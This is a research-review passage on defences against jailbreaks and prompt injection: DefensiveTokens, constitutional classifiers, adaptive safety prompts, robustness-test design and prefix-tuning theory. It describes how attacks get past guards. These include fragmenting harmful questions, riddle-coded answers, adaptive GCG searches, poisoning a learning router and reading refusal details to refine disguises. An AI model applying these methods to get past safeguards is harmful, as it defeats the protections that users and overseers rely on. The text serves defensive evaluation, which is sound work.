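### Five vectors against prompt injection

A more careful comparison comes from the related problem of prompt injection, where the user is honest but a web page or document that the model reads for them contains planted instructions. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five vectors, totalling about 20,000 numbers, that go in front of the whole input and stay the same for every request.

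The training set had 51,000 instructions, half of them with an injection added. The target was always the undefended model's answer to the clean version, which trained the vectors to make the model ignore the injection while keeping its usual style. Training took an hour on four large GPUs, about as much computation as fine-tuning needs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared these DefensiveTokens with three fine-tuned defences on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. StruQ trains on the same examples but changes the model's weights, through either full fine-tuning or LoRA. SecAlign also penalises answers that follow the injection. The figures below are averages over the four models. The first three columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model.

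| Defence | Ordinary attacks (TaskTracker) | Attacks on tool use (InjecAgent) | Optimised attacks (GCG) | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 26.6% | 95.2% | 29.8% |
| Written reminder | 27.2% | 33.3% | 97.9% | 27.4% |
| DefensiveTokens | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.8% | 29.7% |
| StruQ, LoRA | 0.2% | 1.5% | 38.4% | 29.6% |
| StruQ, full fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.6% | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 0.5% | 2.0% | 37.4% | 28.7% |

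Against ordinary attacks, the five DefensiveTokens vectors worked as well as fine-tuning and barely reduced answer quality. The written reminder did not help. Against optimised attacks, fine-tuning did better on average, but results differed greatly between models. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded 37.5% of the time against DefensiveTokens and less than 5% of the time against each fine-tuned defence. On Falcon 3, DefensiveTokens did better than both LoRA defences. The attack was adaptive, meaning the attacker knew the five vectors and optimised against them.

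The vectors also seem to have less capacity than fine-tuning. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained 20 vectors for Llama 3.1 with SecAlign's harder objective, the share of preferred answers fell from 29.1% to 19.6%. With LoRA and the same objective, it fell only to 27.5%.

No written prompt is likely to match the trained vectors, which were more than 100 times as large as the embeddings of ordinary words, measured by the sum of absolute values.

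DefensiveTokens have a practical advantage over fine-tuning because a developer can leave the vectors out when a request involves no untrusted text, and the provider can process both kinds of request together on one copy of the model. But Chen, Wang and colleagues state that DefensiveTokens do not apply to jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. A defence against jailbreaks has to assess what the user is asking for, whereas a defence against injection can ignore anything in the untrusted text that looks like an instruction.

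### Guard classifiers under sustained attack

Anthropic's guard classifiers have had far more adversarial testing than any adaptive prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, a different group from Sysformer's) describes guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier reads the user's input, and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so the software can stop the answer partway through.

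Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field, and use it to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A lighter version refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the guards. It raised refusals in Claude's normal traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A bug bounty on the first-generation system did find one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

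*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. One scatters the pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and has the model put them together. The other gets the model to answer in riddles or code names that look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. Disguises like these can also make the model worse at its task. On hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. A guard can therefore help even when an attack gets through, because the disguise used to get past it may make the answer worse.

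The new system evaluates each answer together with the question. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the guarded model's hidden states, checks every exchange and adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

In the table, a serious break is an attack that got at least half the unguarded model's level of detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

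| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious breaks found | Refusals in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

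The cost saving is the most convincing result. If the earlier design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%, although the two designs guard different models.

The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on few breaks. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the third system in the table, with considerable effort and automated tools.

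Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05%, about one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% from 2025. When they reran the earlier design, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the improvement did not come from the new architecture.

Anthropic's results can't be fairly compared with Sysformer's over-refusal rates of 3% to 20%, because few people ask Claude about anything close to nerve agents, whereas JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are deliberately similar to its harmful ones. Anthropic's guards also cover one narrow field, while Sysformer is meant to cover every kind of harm. Anthropic's results show how well a guard can perform with plenty of data and a clear target, but most deployers have neither.

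### Training a guard's behaviour into a prompt

A phone may not have enough memory to run a guard alongside the main model. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues therefore trained a fixed soft prompt of 100 vectors to imitate a model and its guard together (*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, 2026).

For each training request, the unprotected model writes an answer *y*, and a guard with 1 billion parameters estimates the probability *a* that the answer is safe. The soft prompt then learns from the loss

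−*a* × min(0, log q(*y*) − log *a*) − (1 − *a*) × min(0, log q(refusal) − log(1 − *a*))

where q is the probability the model assigns to a response with the soft prompt in place. If *a* is close to 1, training mostly preserves the original answer. If it is close to 0, training mostly makes a stock refusal more probable. The min operations stop the reward once each response is as probable as the guard's estimate says it should be. Nobody has to label the requests, because the guard does that during training.

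The soft prompt added 9% to 10% to the computation per token on all four models tested. A guard more than doubled the computation for the smallest model, Llama 3 1B, but added only 39% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The soft prompt's saving over a guard therefore shrinks as the main model grows.

Alfarra and colleagues report a safety gain of about 20 points on HarmBench for two of the models, but they trained with one version of Llama Guard and scored the answers with another. By the ratings of Granite Guardian, a guard from a different family, the defense raised the share of safe answers from 92.25% to 98.25% on Llama 3 1B and from 95.75% to 98.50% on the 3B model. These gains are much smaller, partly because Granite Guardian already rated most of the undefended answers safe.

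The soft prompt also learned the guard's tendency to refuse safe requests. On 2,000 requests that the dataset labels safe, the 3B model alone refused 27.25%, the model with its guard 35.90%, and the model with the soft prompt 36.10%. A variant trained with a different distance measure, KL divergence, refused 84.60%, although its safety scores were just as good.

The soft prompt affects every answer, and it lowered accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems from 52.5% to 48.5%. A guard should mostly avoid this loss because it rarely has reason to block a maths answer and does not change the answers it lets through.

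Alfarra and colleagues also trained LoRA and a steering vector to imitate the same guard. With about as many trained parameters as the soft prompt, LoRA did worse than the soft prompt at all seven learning rates they tried, sometimes by more than 20 points. However, the lowest of those rates was nearly four times the one Chen, Wang and colleagues used for LoRA, so LoRA might have done better at a lower learning rate. Matching the number of parameters also restricted LoRA to a rank of 2 or 3, although a deployer could easily use a higher rank.

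### Is an adaptive prompt a classifier in disguise?

Sysformer and DDPO mostly learn when to give a stock refusal and when to answer. A guard classifier followed by a refusal message does much the same job, and the deployer can read its score, adjust its threshold and test it separately.

Good evidence supports this sceptical view. Cunningham and colleagues' probe relies on the kind of separation that Zheng and colleagues found in frozen models' hidden states. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, it missed only about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a fine-tuned classifier. A module that reads those hidden states may simply be detecting harm and turning the result into a vector. Alfarra and colleagues also show that a prompt can reproduce a guard's behaviour fairly closely, including its rate of over-refusal.

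A guard that only blocks cannot make an overcautious model answer, whatever its threshold, because every request it lets through still goes to the same model, which may refuse it. Sysformer and DDPO, by contrast, both got Llama-2 to answer many harmless prompts that it had refused.

This is a strong argument against "classifier plus refusal", but not against a classifier that switches between two fixed prompts, one encouraging refusal and one encouraging an answer. Nobody seems to have tested that design against Sysformer or DDPO. In the closest comparison, Sharma and colleagues trained five fixed vectors that are appended to each request. Like DRO's vectors, these never change but can still affect each request differently. They produced refusal gaps of 50 to 60 points on JailbreakBench, compared with 70 to 93 for Sysformer. With the fixed vectors, models rarely refused harmless prompts but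 also failed to refuse many harmful ones. The vectors may also have been as undertrained as the paper's other fixed soft prompt.

A classifier can also lead to responses other than refusal. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that first identifies the type of risk, then complies, refuses or offers safer guidance. PACT gave safe responses 95.9% of the time over five test sets, compared with 97.6% for OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b. But on two of those sets, gpt-oss-120b's average helpfulness was only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it mostly refused. PACT scored higher overall on a measure that rewards safe, helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones (0.201 against 0.154). HiRoute's more useful answers to risky requests might likewise come from what it does after classifying a request, rather than from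 the fine detail of its mixed prompts.

An experiment could settle the question by giving the same frozen model the same requests in three ways:

1. A classifier trained on the module's labels and hidden states blocks the requests it considers harmful, and the frozen model answers the rest.
2. The same classifier chooses between two well-trained fixed prompts.
3. The module computes a prompt for every request as usual.

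The researchers would adjust all three methods to refuse the same share of ordinary harmless requests. They would then test each method on plainly harmful requests, on harmless requests that the frozen model tends to refuse, and on mixed requests where the best answer is partial, such as a novelist's question about a pharmacy alarm. Human raters would score how helpful and how harmful each answer is. Test sets of 30 prompts would be far too small, because telling a 95% success rate from a 90% one takes roughly 430 requests of each kind per method, or fewer if the analysis pairs the methods' answers to the same request.

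If the second method did as well as the third, the module would in effect be a classifier that chooses between two prompts. This is the likely result for Sysformer and DDPO, because their training rewards only two kinds of response. A computed prompt is most likely to be worth the extra effort on the mixed requests, but neither Sysformer nor DDPO was trained on them.

### What a deployer gives up with each

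| | Adaptive prompt | Fine-tuning | Guard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary API for text; embeddings or hidden states for vectors | Weights, or a provider's training service | Inputs and outputs; hidden states for a probe |
| Training cost | Little or none for written prompts; usually gradients through the frozen model for vectors | Gradients through the model, less memory with LoRA | None for a ready-made guard; examples and a smaller model to train for a custom one |
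| Added delay | Very little for one computed vector, several model calls for an agent's report | None after merging | Another model's running time, or almost none for a probe |
| Speed of revision | Minutes for text, retraining for vectors | Retraining and full retesting | Immediate for a threshold, retraining for new kinds of harm |
| Typical failure | The module misjudges the request and gives the model the wrong instruction | Lost ability or extra refusals on unrelated requests | A disguised request gets through, or a harmless one gets a blunt refusal |

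The main attraction of a written prompt is that it can be revised quickly, but this also lets errors through quickly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, promised tighter review and started publishing the prompts. In July, after another update, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said the update had been live for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying language model. It blamed instructions that told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

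A safety prompt would reach users by the same route as these two changes, though neither was a safety prompt. xAI could remove the July instructions quickly, which would have been much harder if it had trained the same attitude into the weights. The episodes are a good reason to run a changed prompt through the same tests as a changed model, even if an update then takes hours instead of minutes. An adaptive system needs even more testing, because a mistake in one of a router's 90 prompts may affect only a small share of requests and go unnoticed for longer.

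### Using them together

A deployer can combine these methods. PACT splits rules between the weights and the prompt according to how often they change. Si and colleagues trained the rules on the most serious harms, such as child abuse and violent extremism, into the weights, and the model checks these first. The deployer can then use the prompt to set rules for less serious risks and choose a response to each. For example, a medical service could allow detailed questions about drugs without loosening the rules on weapons.

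A similar division would suit a frozen model. A lightweight probe could let clearly harmless requests through untouched, as HiRoute's gate does, and block clearly harmful ones. Only the uncertain requests would get an adaptive prompt. This would limit the prompt's side effects and reserve its extra computation for requests where a careful, partial answer is most useful. Xu and colleagues come close to this with their guard reports, but they attach one to every request that the guard does not block.

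Layered safeguards help most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and an external classifier agreed less often than two external classifiers did, and that averaging the outputs of the probe and the external classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. A prompt module that reads the same hidden states as the probe might miss the same disguised requests, so pairing it with a guard that reads the text independently would probably be safer.

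The layers can also interfere with one another. Sharma and colleagues suggest that any fine-tuning method can be applied on top of Sysformer, but fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the computed prompt. A deployer who later fine-tunes the model would have to retest the module and might have to retrain it.

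## How far the robustness tests can be trusted

Most of the low attack success rates for adaptive prompts come from tests in which the attacker did not know the defence existed. Such tests are good evidence of protection against someone who copies a jailbreak from a website, but weak evidence of protection against someone who studies the defended system and looks for a way around it.

### Stored, transferred and adaptive attacks

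A stored jailbreak is a fixed text, usually from a public collection, that researchers can try on any model. In a transferred attack, the attacker optimises the attack against an undefended model and then uses it on a defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker develops the attack against the defended system itself, including any prompt module. "Adaptive" here describes the attacker, who can adapt to a fixed prompt as well as to an adaptive one.

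Let M(*x*) be the undefended model's answer to an input *x*, D(*x*) the defended system's answer, and *h* a score for how harmful an answer is. The tests then measure different things:

- stored: the average of *h*(D(*x*)) over a fixed list of inputs
- transferred: *h*(D(*x*′)), where *x*′ is an input that makes *h*(M(*x*′)) high
- adaptive: the highest *h*(D(*x*)) that the attacker can find

An attacker who knows about the defence can still try every stored and transferred attack and keep whatever works, so the success rates of those attacks are only a lower limit on what this attacker can achieve. Even if they are low, the true rate could be much higher. An adaptive test also gives only a lower limit, since a better attacker might find something that the test's attacker missed. But it is far more informative, because its attacker searches for weaknesses in this particular defence.

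As an extreme case, suppose a deployer blocks 200 known jailbreaks by exact match. A test with those 200 texts gives an attack success rate of zero, but a jailbreak with one word changed gets past the filter. A trained module is less crude, but if the same templates appear in training and testing, part of its score may come from recognising them.

Transferred attacks can also fail because any extra text or vectors change the model's hidden states, even if the additions have nothing to do with safety. A string found by GCG depends on its precise effect on those states. Researchers could check for this by inserting an irrelevant prompt of the same length and measuring how far the success rate falls.

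Earlier results suggest how much the choice of test matters. Zheng and colleagues' written safety prompt worked well against transferred GCG strings, but the written reminder that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested gave no protection against optimised prompt injections. The prompts and threats also differed, so adaptation is only part of the explanation. In a cleaner comparison in *Steering Beyond the Support*, GCG's success rate more than doubled when the attacker took the steering module into account.

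### The tests behind five systems

The kind of test an attack provides depends on how it is used. PAIR rewrites a request in response to the target's answers, so it is adaptive if the target is the defended system. Sharma and colleagues list it as adaptive, but they seem to have prepared one attacked version of each test prompt per attack and sent the same versions to every model. Used this way, PAIR is a stored attack. Their GCG strings came from a search on a group of other models, so they are transferred attacks.

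The table compares the tests of CCLUB (Zhang and colleagues), Safety Context Injection (Xu and colleagues), Sysformer (Sharma and colleagues), DDPO (Obidov and colleagues), and HiRoute (Chen and colleagues).

| System | Models protected | Attacks | Kind of test | Judge | Over-refusal | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCLUB | One, 0.6 billion parameters | None, only ordinary harmful and harmless questions | None of the three | Reward model for utility, guard classifier for safety | No refusal rate | No |
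| Safety Context Injection | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two Qwen3 models (sizes not given) | Five jailbreaks | Stored | List of refusal phrases, DeepSeek-V3 | No | One multi-turn attack |
| Sysformer | Five, up to about 8 billion | 28 jailbreaks | Stored and transferred | GPT-4o-mini, Llama Guard | Yes, 30 harmless prompts | No |
| DDPO | Five, about 7 to 13 billion | Plain requests and eight jailbreaks | Apparently stored and transferred | Not stated | Yes, 500 difficult harmless prompts | None described |
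| HiRoute | Three of 7 billion, one of 13 billion | Benchmark requests, GCG | Stored and transferred | GPT-5.4, with 20 answers checked by hand | Yes, XSTest | Answer quality only |

None of the five systems appears to have faced an adaptive attack in its authors' own tests. The experiments on Safety Context Injection therefore used a weaker attacker than its threat model describes. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can write prompts strategically, observe the final answers and infer something about the defender from them. They cite PAIR as evidence that a small number of adaptive queries can be enough. But they compared the defended and undefended models on the same sets of attack prompts, so the attacker could not learn from the defender's behaviour.

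HiRoute's results suggest that even attacks designed for a different target may be somewhat effective. If the underlying requests were comparable, the transferred GCG suffixes raised the three smaller models' average share of unsafe answers from about 5% to 12%.

For Sysformer, a wider test gives a less favourable picture than the claim that most models refused almost all jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues took the version trained on six attacks and tried it on all 28 attacks in the StrongREJECT collection. They give refusal rates for four of the five models:

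| Model | Average on the trained attacks | Average with all 28 attacks | Lower quartile with all 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 49.1% | 47.6% | 26.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53.3% | 53.2% | 23.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.5% | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3% | 72.7% | 66.7% |

Sysformer generalised, in the sense that adding unfamiliar attacks hardly lowered the averages. But the models refused only about half to three quarters of the attacked requests, even for attacks used in training. An attacker who can choose will use the most effective attacks, and under the most effective quarter of them, Zephyr refused at most about 27% of the requests. Some of the answers it did give may have been useless to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues do not explain why these figures are so much lower than "almost all".

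### When the request shapes the safety prompt

With a fixed prompt *s*, the attacker looks for a request *x* that makes M(*s* ⊕ *x*) harmful. If the prompt is adaptive, the frozen model receives *s*(*x*) ⊕ *x*, so the attacker's text also influences the instruction meant to guard against it. The module that generates the prompt can respond to signs of an attack, but the attacker can also target the module.

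Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could create new vulnerabilities in Sysformer. They argue that such attacks are harder to construct than attacks on text, because Sysformer uses shallow features of the embeddings and does not reason about meaning, but they call for further research on the risk.

The reply partly holds for an ordinary user, because Sysformer produces no readable output to learn from and nobody can argue with it as they might with a language model. But shallow features may also be easier to manipulate. A few innocent words can change the computed prompt even if the frozen model still interprets the request the same way. A long request could have a similar effect. If ten revealing tokens sit in a 400-token request and Sysformer weights every token equally, those ten receive only 2.5% of the total weight. Training can teach the module to give alarming words more weight,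 and the distractor attack partly tests this.

The reply is much weaker against an attacker who has both the module and the frozen model and who could therefore compute gradients through the pair, as Sharma and colleagues did in training. They have released the code, so other researchers could test how difficult such an attack is.

Safety Context Injection is more exposed to persuasion because its defender is a language model that reads the attacker's words. In the identity-theft example, the educational cover story misled the guard. The system's answers can also reveal the defender's verdict. In the same example, after the GPT-OSS agent blocked the request, the refusal named the categories of harm the agent had found. This detail helps an honest user rephrase a question, but it also lets an attacker learn which disguises are working.

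CCLUB carries a further risk because it keeps learning after deployment. Zhang and colleagues warn of "potential adversarial manipulation of the routing policy" and of biases passed on from the reward models. One of their main experiments had about 100 requests per cluster. At that size, someone who sent another 100 to a typical cluster would supply half of its data and could affect the prompts that other people's requests receive. The attacker does not set the scores directly, but if the guard classifier wrongly rates some harmful answers as safe, repeated requests for such answers would make the router choose the prompts that produce them more often.

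Zhang and colleagues recommend cautious initial settings, a varied set of evaluators and continuous monitoring. A deployer could go further and stop the router from learning from live traffic until somebody has reviewed the new data. The router would then adapt more slowly, though its ability to adapt is the main reason for using it.

If a router chooses among written prompts, the deployer can do a simple check on how much damage manipulation could do. The deployer runs each harmful test request with every prompt in the pool and records whether at least one produces a harmful answer. An attacker with complete control of the router could do no better on those requests, apart from random variation between answers. If that worst case is acceptable, the deployer doesn't need to rely on the router for safety. Otherwise, the deployer should remove the most permissive prompts.

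The equivalent check for HiRoute assumes that every request gets past the gate, which leaves the model undefended. On plain benchmark requests, Vicuna-7B would then give unsafe answers about 8% of the time and Mistral about 47%. HiRoute's safety therefore depends much more on its gate with Mistral than with Vicuna-7B. The possible cases can't be listed this way for Sysformer and DDPO, because they can compute an unlimited number of different vectors.

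### Whether the frozen model follows the prompt

Even when the module chooses the right instruction, the frozen model may not follow it. Adding instructions can make this failure more likely, as Peng and colleagues found with written lists of prohibited topics.

Instructions within one prompt can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues print a sample prompt from CCLUB's pool that defines ten categories of request. The model has to classify each request, apply the matching policy, and follow the strictest policy if several categories fit. One category forbids help with exploiting computer systems, while another allows legitimate technical work that uses words like "exploit". A developer's request for help exploiting a bug on a test server could reasonably fall under both, and the model would then have to refuse it under the stricter policy.

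A model with 0.6 billion parameters may struggle to follow the chosen prompt. Zhang and colleagues score the final answers but do not report how often the model followed that prompt. A low score could therefore mean that the router selected a poor prompt or that the model failed to follow a good one.

A robustness test should separate the module's misjudgments from the frozen model's failures to follow instructions, because they need different repairs. In an invented example, a module misjudges 20 of 200 attacked requests, and 16 of those get harmful answers. It judges the other 180 correctly, but the frozen model still gives harmful answers to 36 of them. The overall attack success rate is 52 out of 200, or 26%. If correcting the module's mistakes lowered the success rate on those 20 requests to that of the other 180, the overall rate would fall only to 20%. Most of the remaining harmful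 answers would occur because the frozen model does not follow the instruction it receives.

### Conversations, agents and larger models

Among the tests of the five systems, only Xu and colleagues' multi-turn version of Chain-of-Lure uses harmful conversations. Without a defence, this attack succeeded every time against DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking on both collections of harmful requests. Xu and colleagues write the request as a single text *x* in their formulas, so it is unclear how much of the earlier conversation the defender reads. A defender that reads each message separately might miss the attack, because each message can look harmless on its own.

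Tests of guard classifiers commonly assume that requests are independent of one another. Zhang and colleagues point out that multi-turn attacks break this assumption, because an attacker may spend several turns changing how the model understands the conversation before making the harmful request. They suggest tracking risk over the whole conversation and giving the router prompts for particular moments, such as one that resets the conversation or one that asks for clarification.

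Chen and colleagues say that their experiments focus mainly on single requests. They also ran MT-Bench, a multi-turn test of ordinary answer quality, but it does not measure how well HiRoute's prompts resist an attack spread over several turns. With HiRoute, MT-Bench scores fell from 5.91 to 5.86 on Mistral, from 4.56 to 4.15 on Vicuna-7B and from 6.04 to 5.41 on Zephyr, so the prompts may do some harm to normal conversations.

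Conversations also raise design questions that single requests don't. If Safety Context Injection kept every report from its DeepSeek-V3.2 agent, at about 300 tokens each, the reports would take up about 12,000 tokens in a conversation with 40 user messages, and an early "Safe" could contradict a later warning. Deleting old reports would avoid both problems, but the frozen model would then lose the history of suspicious messages. Sysformer changes the system prompt at the start of the conversation with every new message, so the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation each time.

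The five adaptive systems' own tests cover chat requests but not agents, which use tools and read outside material. Chen, Wang and colleagues did test their fixed vectors on attacks against tool use. Agents also pose a difficulty for modules that read only the user's message. If a user asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions, such a module would receive a harmless request and could supply a permissive prompt before the agent opened the page. To handle this, the module would have to run again whenever new text arrived and treat that text differently from the user's own words.

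Results on small models may not carry over to large ones. A more capable model may follow a detailed safety instruction more reliably, but it may also understand a disguised request that would have confused a smaller model, and give a more useful harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues note that scores on some safety benchmarks partly reflect a model's general capability. Even HiRoute, which used GPT-5.4 as the judge, was tested on much older and smaller models. Safety Context Injection would be the easiest of the five to test on a current frontier model because it works through an API.

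### What a sufficient test would include

The attacker should know how the defence works and be able to revise attacks after seeing the system's answers. Researchers should run separate tests for an attacker with only a customer's access, which is the usual threat to a service behind an API, and for one with copies of the module and the frozen model, which matters if the weights are public or might leak. In both cases the attacks should target the complete system, because a module that looks robust by itself may still produce prompts that the frozen model ignores.

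Researchers should also fix and publish the attacker's budget. They should report the attack success rate after, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per request, with attacks by both automated methods and skilled people. If the rate is still rising at the end, the test stopped too early to show how much protection remains.

The generated system prompt should be compared with a good written prompt, a well-trained fixed soft prompt and a guard classifier, not only with an undefended model. The same attackers should spend the same effort on each defense and adapt to it. Suppose stored attacks succeed 20% of the time against the fixed written prompt and 3% against the generated one, but adaptive attacks succeed 60% and 57% of the time. The generated prompt would then be useful against copied jailbreaks but add almost nothing against an attacker who adapts to it.

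Researchers should set all defences to the same refusal rate on harmless requests, including ordinary traffic, questions that resemble harmful ones, and harmless requests in the format of known jailbreaks. The test also needs long conversations with harmless endings, because a module that treats every long conversation as an attack would look safe if researchers tested it only on attacks.

People should check a large sample of the answers that the automatic judge labels harmful, and some that it labels safe. These checks are especially important in an adaptive test, because an automated search may find answers that the judge labels harmful but that wouldn't help an attacker.

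The number of requests limits what a good result can establish. If none of *n* independent requests gets a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the underlying rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 30 test requests gets past the safeguard, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 9.5%. With 300 requests, it is about 1%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of request and attacker in the test. Someone with a new method could do better, so a deployer would have to repeat the test as attacks improve and whenever the module, its pool of prompts or the frozen model changes.

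## What a prompt can and cannot change in a frozen model

A mathematical proof, unlike an attack test, can cover every possible prompt or attack, but only for a model simple enough to analyse. Some proofs about prompting set strict limits on what a prompt can do, while others show that the right prompt can make a frozen model do almost anything. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the frozen model, some of which describe models very unlike those that deployers use.

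### Why a prefix cannot redirect a single attention layer

An attention layer gives each token a weight based on its relevance score. If token *j* has the score *s*ⱼ, its weight is

Aⱼ = e^(*s*ⱼ) / (sum of e^(*s*) over all tokens)

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) worked out how these weights change when a prefix, a set of trained vectors inserted at every layer, comes before the request. Any written or soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so those prompts share a prefix's limits.

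Take a prefix of one vector with the score *s*₀. Within the layer, it leaves the scores of the request's tokens alone and only adds e^(*s*₀) to the sum in the denominator. If the prefix ends up with a share *a* of the attention, the weight of every other token becomes

new Aⱼ = (1 − *a*) × Aⱼ

Suppose a layer processing the question about killing a Python process gives "kill" an attention weight of 0.6 and "Python" 0.4. A prefix that takes half the attention reduces these weights to 0.3 and 0.2. Their ratio is still 1.5, and no prefix can make this layer attend more to "Python" than to "kill".

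The layer's output at each position changes from *t* to

*a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *t*

where *v* is computed from the prefix alone. The prefix therefore pulls every output towards the same vector, and the request affects only the strength of the pull. A longer prefix offers several vectors to pull towards. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, attention was divided among the prefix's positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, so the prefixes made little use of this freedom.

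A pull in one direction is often enough to select a skill that the model already has. Petrov and colleagues trained a small model on four tasks with lists of digits: sorting them in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each and adding two to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task was wanted, and without a prefix the model did each about a quarter of the time. With a one-vector prefix, it did the chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. With a prefix, a deeper model combined two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy.

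Prefix tuning failed to teach two new tasks that other fine-tuning methods could teach. A model trained only on ascending sorts reached 85% accuracy on descending sorts after full fine-tuning but 0% with a trained prefix. When the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurred, LoRA reached 92% and a prefix with the same number of trained parameters reached 0%.

At least for a chat model, refusing a harmful request is closer to selecting an existing skill than to learning a new one. Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their safety prompts moved requests along a refusal direction without making harmful requests easier to distinguish from harmless ones. DDPO's large gains on models with little safety training also fit this account, because those models evidently could refuse but seldom did.

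### Deeper layers and computed prompts

The ratio is the same with and without the prefix only within a single layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeats this qualification, noting that prefixes in lower layers change the inputs to higher layers. The prefix moves the first layer's outputs towards *v*, and the second layer computes its scores from those moved outputs. If that raises the score of "Python" by 1 relative to "kill", the ratio of the "kill" weight to the "Python" weight falls from 1.5 to about 0.55, so "Python" now gets more attention.

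Petrov and colleagues derived this effect themselves for two attention layers with nothing in between. The prefix adds terms to the second layer's scores, each of which depends on only one of the two tokens being compared. Unlike fine-tuning, the prefix cannot change how the layer matches the two tokens with each other. Petrov and colleagues argue that prefixes are therefore less powerful than fine-tuning in deep models too, but their evidence comes from small models and toy tasks.

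*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in real language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. Some of this may just be the prefix taking a larger share of the attention, which the one-layer result allows. Still, that result is no reason to think that a prompt cannot affect which words a deep model attends to.

When the prefix depends on the request, as in Sysformer, the algebra for the first layer stays the same, so the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 still shrink in proportion. But *v* can now differ between requests, and the module can compute it with its own attention patterns. For example, a module could sort a list in descending order and put the result in the prompt, so that the frozen model only has to copy it. This is an inference from the formula, which Petrov and colleagues did not apply to computed prompts. It suggests that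 an adaptive prompt can get around some of the limits on a fixed one, but only because the module has learned the skill that the frozen model lacks.

DDPO and HiRoute insert their vectors after the request instead of before it. Petrov and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to soft prompts in that position, because the deeper hidden states there depend on the request. When they wrote, it was an open question whether such prompts are more powerful.

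### The case for very powerful prompts

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by Petrov and the same two co-authors, shows that one attention layer with suitable frozen weights can approximate any continuous function on the surface of a sphere, to any accuracy, given the right prefix. Petrov had set out to prove a fundamental limit on prompting but eventually proved himself wrong, as he recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025).

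The prefix works as a lookup table. Each of its vectors stores a sample point *p*ₖ and the value *f*(*p*ₖ) that the function should have there. For an input *x*, the layer returns a weighted average of the stored values, in which the weight of each value is proportional to

e^(λ × *x*·*p*ₖ)

On a sphere, *x*·*p*ₖ increases as *x* and *p*ₖ get closer, so nearby samples count most. The number λ sets how quickly a sample's influence falls with distance.

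A table might have only two entries, 0 for "answer" and 1 for "refuse". If a request has a product of 0.5 with the first point and 0.9 with the second, and λ is 5, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the output is 0.88. More entries and a larger λ can reproduce a more complicated rule.

This is consistent with the fixed ratio because the layer does not need to change how the request's tokens attend to one another. The construction makes them attend almost entirely to the prefix. Adding layers with specially chosen weights extends the result to functions of whole sequences.

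Petrov and his co-authors built these weights by hand, and he considers the construction for whole sequences highly unlikely to arise in a model trained on real data. The prefix may also have to be absurdly long. The proof applies to spheres of dimension *m* = 8 or more, and its bound on the length grows in proportion to

(1/ε)^(10 + 14*m* + 4*m*²)

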